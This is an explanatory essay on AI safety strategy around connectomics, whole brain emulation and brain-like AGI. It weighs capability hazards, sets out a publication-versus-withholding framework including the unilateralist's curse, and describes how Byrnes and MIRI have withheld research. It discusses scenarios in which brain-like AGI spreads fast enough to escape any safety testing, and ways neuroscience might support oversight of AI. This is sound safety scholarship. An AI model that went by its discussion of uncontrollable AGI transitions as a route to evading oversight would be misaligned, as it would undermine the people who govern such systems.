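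Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports that researchers have since mapped a male fly too. They could compare that map with a female's to look for the circuits behind behaviours that differ between the sexes, such as courtship. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male's central brain belong to types that differ between the sexes or that only males have. Byrnes would like something close to this for social drives, because it narrows the search for the relevant circuits without revealing anything about how flies learn.

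*C. elegans* is a reason not to expect too much from a connectome. The worm has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had its connectome for about forty years, yet nobody has produced a faithful simulation of it. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how others responded. The signals did not spread as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch.

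The hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, which are chemicals of this kind. It may therefore resemble the worm more than the fly's feeding circuit, in which case people who study drives will learn less than they hope from wiring alone. Byrnes anticipates part of this problem. He says the data would be better if they also showed which neurons release and detect each neuropeptide, and E11 has told him that its method is compatible with measuring this. A funder could make such labels a condition of the grant. The labels would raise y, the benefit to people who study drives, more than they would raise x.

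The most useful map for safety would also have to cover more than the hypothalamus. In the invented mouse study, the important connection runs from the cortex through a relay to the hypothalamus. If technicians map only a block around the hypothalamus, they will see fibres entering it but not which cortical cells sent them. Tracing those fibres would mean mapping much of the cortex too, which creates the capability hazard.

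### Where mouse and human mapping stands

In 2023 Byrnes wrote that it was not crazy to hope for a complete primate connectome in the 2020s and a complete human one in the 2030s. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led work on the first adult fly connectome replied that this was wrong. According to the engineer, neuroscientists in the field thought mapping a whole mouse brain might take roughly a decade, and even that was somewhat optimistic. Imaging methods would have to change fundamentally to handle larger brains, and people still had to correct the software's tracing. The engineer expected primate connectomes within a few decades, and AGI by another route well before anyone emulated a human brain.

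Byrnes replied that he was describing a hope, not a forecast. He thought new techniques might scale much better, particularly E11's plan to give each neuron a molecular barcode so that software could recognise the same cell in different slices. The engineer has been right so far. According to the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet, and a primate's is much larger.

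Correcting the tracing of neurons by hand accounts for most of the cost of mapping a brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the tracing would cost a further $7–21 billion. For a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, by the memo's calculation.

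The costs are more manageable for part of the brain. A block of 15 cubic millimetres, about enough to hold a mouse's hypothalamus, is 3% of the mouse brain. If costs rise in proportion to volume, Wellcome's figures imply $6–9 million for imaging and $210–630 million for correction. If better software removed 95% of the correction work, the rest would cost about $10–30 million, which a single large donor could afford.

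Cheaper tracing would help people who map the cortex as much as people who map other regions. So a funder has the most influence over which regions people map first and who is ready to use the data. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health chose the hippocampus and its surroundings for the first large piece of a mouse connectome, about 10 cubic millimetres. The hippocampus is a sensible choice for studying memory, but by the ordering argument it is the wrong place to start.

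### Why some people want whole brain emulation first

Better connectomes would bring whole brain emulation closer, which Byrnes counts as a further benefit. If the person scanned is kind and fairly clever, her emulation should be too, whereas a newly designed AGI might have alien motives and unknown abilities. People could run many copies of the emulation at high speed to work on AI safety. In principle, governments could allow emulations and ban every other kind of AGI. Even if an emulation ran too slowly to do useful work, another AI could study it to learn what humans value.

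Emulating a brain would require much more than a connectome, which leaves out things such as the chemical state of each cell, gene activity, and brain cells that aren't neurons. Nobody can measure and simulate all of it, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. Byrnes thinks this requires understanding what each part of the brain is for and how it works. He expects somebody to use that understanding to build brain-like AGI before the emulation is ready.

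The worry is an old one. Byrnes cites the report of a workshop connected with the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, as an example of the traditional view that emulation before other AGI would be desirable but is unrealistic. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to bring about another. He wrote that a push for emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which copies some features of the brain without reproducing any particular brain. He saw reason to think this more dangerous than AI built without copying the brain, so people who pushed for emulation as the best outcome could end up causing the worst one.

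Bostrom also pointed out that humanity would still have to deal with more powerful AI after developing emulations, and so would face the risks of two transitions instead of one. He concluded that the emulation-first path should look attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about how people would handle AI without emulations.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they suggested that scanning brains before fully understanding them might be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

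Byrnes arrives at a similar order for a different reason. If complete human connectomes were already stored when people worked out how the cortex works, emulation might arrive almost as early as other brain-like AGI. With luck and very good secrecy, emulations might be the only brain-like AGI for a few years.

He gives several reasons why even this might fail. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from how neurons run them, so translating a person's memories would damage them. AGI builders could also replace any piece they didn't understand with an artificial one, whereas an emulation would need the original. Byrnes suggests that if scientists still didn't understand the drives, they could run the emulation for a minute, before it becomes deranged, and ask it what feels wrong.

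Byrnes later wrote a post explaining his pessimism about emulating a brain without understanding it. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, wants to map a human brain and then simulate it. Byrnes hopes the mapping will succeed but doubts that the simulation will. He says that experts disagree about simulation and that his doubts are based partly on intuition. If he is right, emulation is a weaker reason to support connectomics, and the case for connectomics depends almost entirely on what it reveals about drives.

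### Partial emulations

The most advanced whole-animal simulation is still of *C. elegans*. According to the memo, the best version, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement but cannot learn and doesn't represent an individual worm. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) suggests that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Schons, who helped write the report, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

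A funder of whole brain emulation has to consider what the research would produce before it succeeds. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) argues that scientists will emulate some features of the brain long before they can emulate all of them, and that AI companies are better equipped to exploit these partial emulations than the scientists who made them. On this argument, a project that solves anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem does harm, and only complete success does good. A secret project that released nothing until it was finished would avoid this, but the essay describes such secrecy as implausible for work on that scale.

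Some scientists hope to fill the gaps in their knowledge by using machine learning to train the unknown parts of an emulation until the whole behaves correctly. One successful fly model already works somewhat like this. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of the fly's motion-vision system and trained the unknown properties of its neurons to detect movement. The result matched recordings from 26 earlier studies. This is harmless in a model of fly vision, but the essay objects that in a human emulation, the trained parts would add capability without making the emulation more human, so it would gradually stop being the trustworthy person that people wanted to copy.

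The essay comes from a self-described non-expert in neuroscience, and its argument is weaker against projects that don't involve learning. According to the memo, most current plans keep connection strengths fixed, except for changes lasting seconds at most. Such an emulation would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and could not form new memories. It would reveal little about the cortex's learning algorithm, but it would also be of little use for solving AI safety. Including learning would make an emulation useful, but it would also make a partial version dangerous.

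According to the memo, adding learning would require data on how a neuron of a given type and state changes after receiving given inputs for a given time. A million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million. The resulting dataset would come close to a table of the brain's learning rules, but it would not explain any drives. The ordering argument therefore implies that a funder should refuse to pay for it, even if she strongly supports mapping.

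The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats the hazard as less serious. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The estimate assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience.

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days = about 0.8 days

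This is far below the earlier estimate for the invented mouse paper, which was about a week for one paper. If $100 million paid for 100 such papers, the total would be nearly two years. Most of the difference is because the invented paper contains a new learning rule that an AI developer might use, and very few real papers do. The memo's figure is probably a better guide to ordinary neuroscience, but it treats emulation research as average, and the table of learning rules would be far from average. According to the memo, Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices, including the one with this calculation.

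At least one company is looking for the brain's algorithms to build AI. Flourish, a start-up whose founders include the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, has raised $500 million, according to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company has its own neuroscience laboratory and wants AI that uses less than a tenth of the power of current systems. The essay quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm", which is the discovery Byrnes fears. Any funder who makes cortical data cheaper should count Flourish among the likely users.

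*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says connectomics might be an exception to its argument, though its author only half believes this. One commenter mostly agreed with the essay but counted mapping whole brains as beneficial. The commenter would ask what a project planned to do before judging it by the name "emulation". A useful question is whether the project would measure how connections change.

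### The NeuroAI for AI Safety roadmap

Connectomics is one of several ways in which neuroscience might help with AI safety. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, written for neuroscientists and funders, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) examine seven proposals. They describe each approach, evaluate its effect on safety, judge its feasibility, and recommend next steps. The chapters are ordered from the most concrete engineering to the most conceptual ideas, not by merit.

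They address capability hazard in the second step, where they prefer approaches that help safety "while not drastically increasing capability". They also warn that some ways of copying the brain could increase risk. Their standard for capability is looser than the ordering test. A project that moderately sped up AI could meet it, but would pass the ordering test only if it advanced the understanding of drives even more.

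The table applies the ordering test to their seven proposals. The verdicts are rough and are not theirs.

| Proposal | What it would mostly advance | Ordering test |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the brain's sensory systems to make AI harder to fool | Perception, where AI is already strong | Little effect on the order |
| Simulate animals in virtual bodies, using recordings of brain and behaviour | Depends on the behaviour recorded | Passes only if it focuses on drives |
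| Build detailed simulations from connectomes and recordings | Both sides | Mapping deep structures passes, modelling how connections change fails |
| Scale up models of human reasoning | General intelligence | Probably fails |
| Train AI further on brain data | Existing AI systems | Little effect on the order |
| Infer the brain's loss and reward functions | Drives, and perhaps the signals that train the cortex | Passes for social drives |
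| Use neuroscience methods to examine AI systems | Oversight of AI | Little effect on the order, but useful for safety |

A proposal may be worth funding even if it has little effect on the order. The last proposal, for example, could help people inspect any kind of AI, including language models, so someone who expects language models to reach AGI first might well prefer it to all the others.

The sixth proposal is closest to what Byrnes wants, but its methods may not deliver it. One of them, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a set of rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. An adult's behaviour reflects years of learning as well as her innate drives, so the method might correctly show that she finds money rewarding without revealing the innate circuits in her hypothalamus. A project that found the loss functions that train the cortex would be capabilities research, since those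 are the signals Marblestone thinks AI lacks.

A funder who reads several documents in favour of brain mapping will often be hearing from the same people, so the documents are not independent opinions. Niccolò Zanichelli and Anton Arkhipov co-wrote both the roadmap and the report on brain emulation. Marblestone and Payne also co-wrote the roadmap, and Marblestone commented on a draft of Byrnes's case for connectomics. Some overlap is unavoidable, because the field is small. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

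### Funders on both sides

The Astera Institute has supported both brain-inspired AGI and its safety. It employs Byrnes and has also backed Obelisk, a laboratory that set out to develop AGI using ideas from neuroscience. Obelisk's description of its work included two questions about the Learning subsystem: how an agent keeps adapting to a changing world, and how it works out which of its actions led to a rare reward.

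A funder could defend such a combination by arguing that somebody will build brain-like AGI anyway, and that it is better if the builders talk to safety researchers. The safety researchers would also learn what the builders need, and could test a drive in a working system. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* rejects the idea of having good people do the dangerous research, because others can still use their results to speed up AI. The defence is therefore stronger for a laboratory that keeps its learning algorithms private than for one that publishes them.

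The break-even ratio also applies to a funder's grants as a whole. If an AGI laboratory brings forward the understanding of learning algorithms by six months, the funder's other grants have to bring forward the understanding of drives by more than a year to make up for it, assuming that lead and total time are worth the same. One researcher, however good, would struggle to offset the work of a well-staffed laboratory. If the funder thinks the laboratory is unlikely to find anything so important, it would need another reason to fund it.

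## Deciding whether, when and to whom to disclose

Once a project has results, the researcher has to decide who will see them. She has options between keeping them private and publishing them. These are her main choices, from the most closed to the most open.

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Not pursuing the question | Nobody learns the answer, so nobody can leak it | Nobody finds out whether the answer was useful |
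| Keeping notes private | The idea stays with one person, who can still use it in her own safety work | Nobody corrects her mistakes or builds on what she got right |
| Sharing with a few trusted readers | AI developers don't see the idea unless a reader leaks it | Newcomers can't contribute, and friends may share the same blind spots |
| Publishing the safety conclusion without the mechanism | The part a programmer could use stays private | Readers have to take some of the argument on trust |
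| Delaying | Safety researchers get more time, and the author may learn something that changes her mind | People who would use the result well also have to wait |
| Publishing in full, without code | Anyone who wants a working program still has to write it | The author can never withdraw the mechanism |
| Releasing code | Nothing | People who could not have written the program can now run it |

Some safety researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems argue that if a result would be harmful to publish, its author should usually have worked on something else. That is good advice at the start of a project, but it comes too late for the mouse team, whose awkward figure was a by-product of a study about companionship.

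Keeping notes private takes more care than it used to, because a researcher who asks a commercial chatbot to check her equations is sending them to an AI company.

Publishing only the conclusion works when the conclusion doesn't depend on the mechanism. Byrnes can warn that a machine with a humanlike cortex might lack compassion without explaining how the cortex learns. But if a theorist claims that her learning rule would make a machine ignore its drives, readers need to see the rule to judge the claim.

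### Reasons to withhold

A researcher who is unsure whether to publish a result has a reason to wait, because she can still publish it later but can't undo publication. Once the paper is out, other people will copy it, and even if every copy vanished, somebody would remember the idea.

Authors have far more control over a work before its first release than afterwards. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), Nielsen recalls that years after publishing his book about neural networks, he considered taking it offline because of his doubts about AI. He decided that doing so would be short-sighted and reflexive. It would presumably have achieved little, since neural networks were already widely used.

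Withholding a result isn't perfectly reversible either. A rival may publish first, a student may need the paper to get a job, and a safety researcher who would have built on the result may work on something else for the year.

A record of harmless publications is also less reassuring than it seems, because most papers have little effect on AI and a few, such as the one that introduced the transformer, have an enormous effect. Someone who has published five minor findings without incident has learned almost nothing about what would happen if she published a major one.

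The number of people who could use a result also matters. If only companies with huge data centres could use it, governments could still regulate data centres after publication. If Byrnes's guess about hardware is right, tens of thousands of people could train a brain-like AGI once they knew how. Nobody could then control the result after its release, so the author's decision whether to release it would be the last real safeguard.

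AI developers sometimes read safety research for ideas. Anthropic published work on induction heads, small circuits that help a language model continue a pattern it has seen before, and two later papers on making models more capable cited that work as a main motivation. But that is only two papers, and most progress in AI has come from trial and error and broad insights, with little help from a detailed understanding of networks.

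Secrecy may slow AI progress. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because it caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research. He also blamed the excitement over language models for drawing effort away from everything else, so even on his account it is unclear how much of the delay came from secrecy.

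### Reasons to publish

The dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works suggest that most new ideas about it are wrong. An author who keeps her idea private may spend years basing safety plans on a mistake that a stranger would have spotted quickly. She also checks her idea more carefully when she knows that strangers will read it.

The people best able to find flaws in a learning rule are those who build learning programs, but they are also best able to use the rule. A group of trusted readers chosen for discretion will therefore tend to exclude them, though it can still catch some errors.

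Open work also brings people into the field. A student who wants to work on social drives can't join a discussion held in private documents and may never learn that it exists. The people already in the discussion then decide which ideas deserve attention. Secrecy is much worse when a company hides a powerful learning algorithm, because the company gains power from it and outsiders can't check whether the company is using it safely.

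The most common argument for publishing is that somebody else will find the result anyway. This is often true, and the estimate for the mouse paper allowed 12 months for this to happen. But the argument's strength depends on how long the result would otherwise stay secret, so it is strong when rivals are weeks away but gives little reason to publish when nobody else is looking.

Experience in other fields hasn't settled how cautious to be with hazardous information. The biosecurity experts interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, all at least mid-career, disagreed about whether their field is too cautious or not cautious enough.

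### When disclosure helps the defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent the harm. AI researchers were then arguing over whether to release models that write humanlike text, and many borrowed arguments from computer security, where experts often favour disclosure.

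Disclosure works well for software flaws because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it to everyone. Attackers would also have found many of the flaws without the disclosure. These conditions fail in other fields. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only simple remedy he could offer was to replace the locks. Similarly, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

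Shevlane and Dafoe mainly consider deliberate misuse, whereas the danger from brain-like AGI comes mostly from builders who mean no harm. They suggest in an appendix that their framework could also cover accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. Defences can then include fixing the technology itself, perhaps before anyone publishes it.

The mouse paper's two findings, the relay and the learning rule in the supplementary figure, come out differently under this framework.

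| Question | Learning rule in the figure | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Would AI developers find it without the paper? | Few could, because it takes live mice and microscopes | Few could, and few would look |
| Could they use it? | Perhaps, as one piece of a larger algorithm | Mostly to make a system more sociable |
| Would safety researchers find it without the paper? | Probably not, but few need it | No, since nobody else is studying it |
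| Does it help anyone make AGI safe? | Hardly | Perhaps, if a programmer can copy it |
| Could the safety measure reach every builder? | There is no measure to spread | Only if each builder chooses to install it |

The figure is more like the centrifuge blueprint, and the relay is closer to a software fix, although nobody can send an automatic update to every builder of AGI. If only a few large companies build AGI, safety researchers might persuade them one at a time to adopt the fix. But if Byrnes is right about cheap hardware, they would have to persuade thousands of people, and a published drive would protect the world much less.

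Shevlane and Dafoe also observe that a publication does little for people who could have made the discovery themselves or who can't apply it. It helps the people in between most, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". AI companies are well within it for neuroscience, because they have excellent programmers to apply discoveries but, with a few exceptions such as Flourish, no laboratory animals with which to make them.

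Who gains most from a disclosure depends on what the author releases. An insight most helps skilled people who couldn't have reached it alone, while code most helps less skilled people, because experts can write their own from the paper. That used to be a good reason to publish the paper and withhold the code. Now that AI agents can turn a clear description into a program, withholding the code protects much less than it did in 2020, so the important decision is whether to describe the mechanism at all.

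Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with one part of the earlier estimate of the speed-up. They think researchers should ignore the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory publishes because the others will, the result comes out as soon as any of them has it. Suppose the mouse team and the two larger groups all withheld the rule, and it then stayed unpublished for five years instead of one. Publishing it would bring AGI forward by about five weeks on average, instead of one week.

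That is the right question for a funder, a journal or an institute, which can set a rule for many laboratories at once, but it is less suitable for a team acting alone. The two larger groups have never considered the hazard, and they won't hold back just because a laboratory that hasn't spoken to them does. The team would make a real sacrifice without bringing about the five-year delay.

The framework also leaves out all benefits unrelated to security, as Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge. Someone who studies memory loss might find the supplementary figure more valuable than the rest of the paper.

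### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five laboratories have the same result, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%. So the result gets out with probability 41%, although every laboratory is right nine times out of ten. With twenty laboratories the probability is 88%. In general, for n holders who each have a probability p of making this mistake,

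P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, so harmful acts happen too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased, because people's judgements vary and only one of them has to decide to act. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

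The chance of a mistake depends on how harmful the result is, so the 10% is only an example. Almost nobody would publish an obviously catastrophic result by accident, but someone will nearly always publish a slightly harmful one. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if the harm is as large as the typical error in people's judgement, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit. With four people, the chance that at least one of them publishes is then about 50%.

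"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that each person who could publish a result become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. The simplest way to do this is to talk to the others, since the most optimistic person may have missed something. If they can't talk, each can imagine that her decision settles the matter because everyone else has considered publishing and decided against it, and ask whether she would still publish. In one version of the model, someone who is the only holder of a result should publish whenever the benefit seems greater than zero. If there are four holders, each should publish only if the benefit seems at least as large as the typical error in her judgement.

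People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". A majority vote is a good way to do this. The table uses the same example of a harmful result and a 10% chance of error.

| Holders | Chance that somebody publishes | Chance that a majority votes to publish | Individual error rate that would keep the risk at 10% without a vote |
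|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 88% | Under 0.001% | 0.5% |

Getting one's own error rate down to 0.5% is very hard, but asking a few colleagues and accepting the majority's view is fairly easy. If the people who hold the information can't meet, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each imagine how a vote would go and act on that.

### Where deferring to others goes wrong

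When a researcher asks for advice about a result, more people learn of it and could leak it. Suppose she consults four readers and the five of them decide by majority vote. If each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 10% to 0.9%. But if each reader has a 2% chance of leaking the result, by carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is 7.8%. The total risk is then about 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% risk of deciding alone. With ten readers, the risk of a leak alone would be 18%. She can avoid much of this risk by describing the kind of result she has without revealing it, though the advice she gets will be less specific. Nielsen describes a similar problem for anyone warning about AI. The most convincing argument would be a detailed route to catastrophe, which sensible people hesitate to share.

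Giving each reader a veto creates the opposite problem. If the paper would do good, and each of five people has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. The researcher should therefore ask for opinions and follow the balance, rather than drop the paper because one reader is nervous.

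The arithmetic also holds only if the readers' errors are independent, which is unlikely in a field this small. If all five readers formed their views from Byrnes's posts, they may all be wrong together. In the extreme case, they all make the same errors, and the chance that the group is wrong stays at 10% however many of them vote. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* recommends looking for agreement among people who usually disagree, because such agreement is much better evidence. For the mouse team, that might mean asking an AI engineer who thinks the worry is silly.

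It is also unclear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take an action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. That describes safety researchers who have deliberately avoided studying cortical learning rules. A vote among those who know such a rule would exclude these researchers and favour people who saw no harm in looking for one.

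*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that societies already punish dissent heavily, so another principle in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress. It points to the many admired people in history who acted against the consensus, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. They reply that people in past centuries may have been too deferential for other reasons, and that the curse may have offset some of that deference. Successful rebels are also easier to remember than failed ones.

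The objection is weaker for scientific papers than for most things, because scientists are under pressure to publish. They win jobs and grants by being first. A neuroscience team defies convention by leaving out its most original figure, and other neuroscientists would almost certainly vote to put it back. Advice to defer to the group is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which group. The group should include people who understand the hazard and people who doubt it, but few people in neuroscience departments have considered the hazard at all.

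Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often make the curse unimportant. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. The mouse paper's figure would face no equivalent of a drug trial, because peer reviewers will check whether it is true and nobody after them has the job of checking whether it is dangerous.

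The curse also applies only to people who are trying to do what is best for everyone. The two larger groups will almost certainly publish because that is what laboratories do, not because they have weighed the hazard and misjudged it. The mouse team's modesty won't change that, but talking to the two groups might.

### If somebody works out the whole algorithm

Most decisions about disclosure concern fragments. Byrnes has described what would happen with the complete algorithm, and he doesn't see a good option.

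If knowledge of how brain-like AGI works spread, thousands of people would be working from a known recipe, and the transition to superintelligence would take far less than one researcher's upper estimate of two years. That would leave no time to study early systems or to use them to strengthen the world's defences.

If the algorithm stays secret, outsiders can't evaluate its risks and most safety researchers can't work on it. The small group that knows it has to solve the safety problem more or less alone, and also has sole control of a technology that could overpower everyone else's.

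As a middle course, one group with excellent secrecy and a long lead could use that lead for careful testing. Byrnes thinks this could slow the transition by months but not years, and he doesn't expect anyone to do it. The group could also get some independent criticism from a few outside evaluators who promise confidentiality, but the public would have to trust them, and they couldn't replace a whole field of researchers.

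Byrnes objects to forcing everyone to publish, which would in theory prevent a monopoly on the knowledge. He argues that it would make the transition even faster, and that nobody could enforce it against a small group with a few chips. Even with the algorithm public, he expects whoever gets ahead first to stay ahead, because a capable system can help its owner acquire more computing power. He also finds it hard to imagine governments classifying papers about toy models as they classify nuclear secrets. Researchers themselves would therefore have to decide whether to publish or withhold their work.

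People who expect AI to improve gradually see less of a dilemma. If each advance is small, publishing it lets others test it and adapt before the next one. Secrecy is then the greater danger, because it could turn many small steps into one large surprise. Someone who rejects Byrnes's guesses about computing power and remaining research should therefore be much more willing to publish.

Even someone who accepts them can ease the dilemma by publicly doing safety research that doesn't require the algorithm while the algorithm is still unknown. That is a strong reason to publish findings about social drives promptly and in full, since they will be much less useful if they come out in the same year as the algorithm.

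### What the mouse team should do

The team should publish its findings about the relay so that safety researchers can use them. It should release the behavioural results, the recordings from the relay and the hypothalamus, and the analysis code.

Whether to publish the supplementary figure is harder to decide. The earlier estimates were that the paper advances the understanding of drives by 1.2 months and of learning algorithms by 0.24 months, and nearly all of the 0.24 comes from the figure. If a month of lead and a month of total time count equally, the figure does 0.48 months of harm, because it shortens both by 0.24. Leaving it out is better if that reduces the relay result's 1.2-month benefit by less than 0.48 months, or 40%. The decision therefore depends on how many readers would not believe the relay result without the figure.

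They would probably not lose that much confidence. The sceptic wants to know whether the relay learned from the cortex. The team can report that the relay's response grew over the days the mice got to know each other, and that activity in the cortex predicted it. Readers couldn't learn from either statement when individual cells change their connections or which chemical they need. Blocking signals from the cortex would be more convincing, but that experiment needs new mice. By the same estimates, the paper loses 0.05 months of its value for each month of delay, so it isn't worth holding back the whole paper for more than about ten months to replace the figure. The team could also publish now and add the blocking experiment later.

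Removing the figure achieves nothing if the team posts the recordings behind it, because an AI agent could redraw the figure from the data. The team therefore has to ask the institute for permission to withhold the cortical recordings made during the learning period, or to share them only on request. If the institute refuses, the team might as well include the figure and get credit for it.

The paper should state plainly that the team also recorded from the cortex and isn't releasing those data yet, because hiding this would mislead readers about the evidence. But a paragraph on why the data might be dangerous would create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and would probably draw more readers to the figure than the supplement would.

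Before any of this, the team should ask a safety researcher who works on social drives whether the relay would be useful without the details of cortical learning. She can answer without seeing the figure, so asking her carries almost no risk. If she says yes, the team can describe the figure in general terms to somebody who builds AI systems and ask whether anyone would try such a rule. The team should approach the two larger groups last. If they agreed to hold back the rule too, withholding it would be several times as valuable, but asking them would reveal to two competitors that the rule matters.

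The team should release the figure at once if either of the larger groups posts the rule or somebody shows that the rule follows from older papers, because withholding the figure would no longer protect anything. It should do the same if the chemical turns out only to keep the cells healthy. If reviewers reject the relay result without the figure, the loss from omitting it is probably more than 40%, and the team should put it back in the supplement without mentioning it in the title.

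The estimate of a week could also prove far too low, if a member of the team tries the rule in a toy model and the model learns something difficult that existing methods can't. She should then stop circulating drafts that contain the figure, tell as few people as she needs for sound advice, and keep the model's code off any shared server until they have decided together what to do.

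## How withholding has worked in practice

The mouse team would not be the first to hold back a result because of what others might do with it. Some AI safety researchers already do this, and physicists did it with nuclear fission around the start of the Second World War. People who keep secrets rarely publish an account of how it went, so the evidence is patchy and comes mostly from those involved.

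### Byrnes and a commenter who stopped

In early 2022, a computational neuroscientist commented on the first post of Byrnes's introductory series, asking which kinds of artificial network Byrnes would count as brain-like. Byrnes replied that he would write a lot about the signals that train a system and much less about how the system learns from them. He called the latter "the gory details of the neocortical algorithm" (the neocortex is most of the human cortex). He said it was the last thing about the brain he wanted anyone to figure out, because it would help greatly with building AGI and only slightly with making it safe.

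He knew that nearly everyone in computational neuroscience was working on those details and that he couldn't stop them. But he could set an example by discussing them as little as he could, while encouraging work on safer topics. He admitted he hadn't always done so. His long post on dopamine from the year before, for instance, discusses the loops that connect the cortex to deeper structures.

Encouragement has been easier than withholding. In *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), an episode of the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, Byrnes argued for working out compassion in advance and said he was eager for more people to work on his list of open problems.

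Keeping quiet about the algorithm is harder, because anyone who explains how future AI will differ from today's AI is also describing what today's AI lacks. Byrnes once wrote in the opening post of his series that popular machine-learning methods mostly lacked the ability to form thoughts that combine immediate actions, predictions and flexible plans in one model of the world. An AI developer could have read that as a suggestion, though the passage was too vague to do much harm. Byrnes later deleted it, but only because a reader asked whether language models could now do this, and he decided that the point was hard to pin down and not very relevant.

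Byrnes does not appear to have announced a different practice since. He revised the opening post in June 2026, and he still argues publicly that human intelligence has a fairly simple core. If any of his confidence in that claim rests on details he has left out, readers can't fully check his reasoning.

A commenter on Byrnes's review of a book by Hawkins had gone further and given up the research itself, after realising that working out the brain's algorithm could do harm if it came before enough safety work. The commenter had studied neuroscience for several years and pictured the brain as thousands of similar loops, each running from a patch of cortex through deeper structures and the cerebellum and back to the same patch. They thought the published data were enough, or very nearly enough, to work out the algorithm.

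Nobody can tell whether this delayed anything. Most theories of the cortex are wrong, so the commenter probably gave up one that would have failed. Readers of the comment also learn roughly what shape the answer has and that an informed person believes the data are sufficient. Someone who stops for safety reasons protects the idea better by not mentioning it, but then nobody else learns that stopping is an option. Byrnes replied with a link to his dopamine post and an invitation to talk privately.

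### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit and one of the oldest AI safety organisations. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares, then its executive director, announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit for safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction to dangerous research it had seen, in a field where people routinely post their papers online.

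Soares wanted to understand more clearly what it means for a machine to pursue a goal, but he couldn't predict whether that understanding would also make AI more capable. He compared two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound for every number, makes results more reliable without making computers faster, so nobody would worry about publishing it. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who invented the neural networks that can do so relied on it heavily. Soares thought MIRI should wait, perhaps for a very long time, before releasing ideas that might turn out like probability theory.

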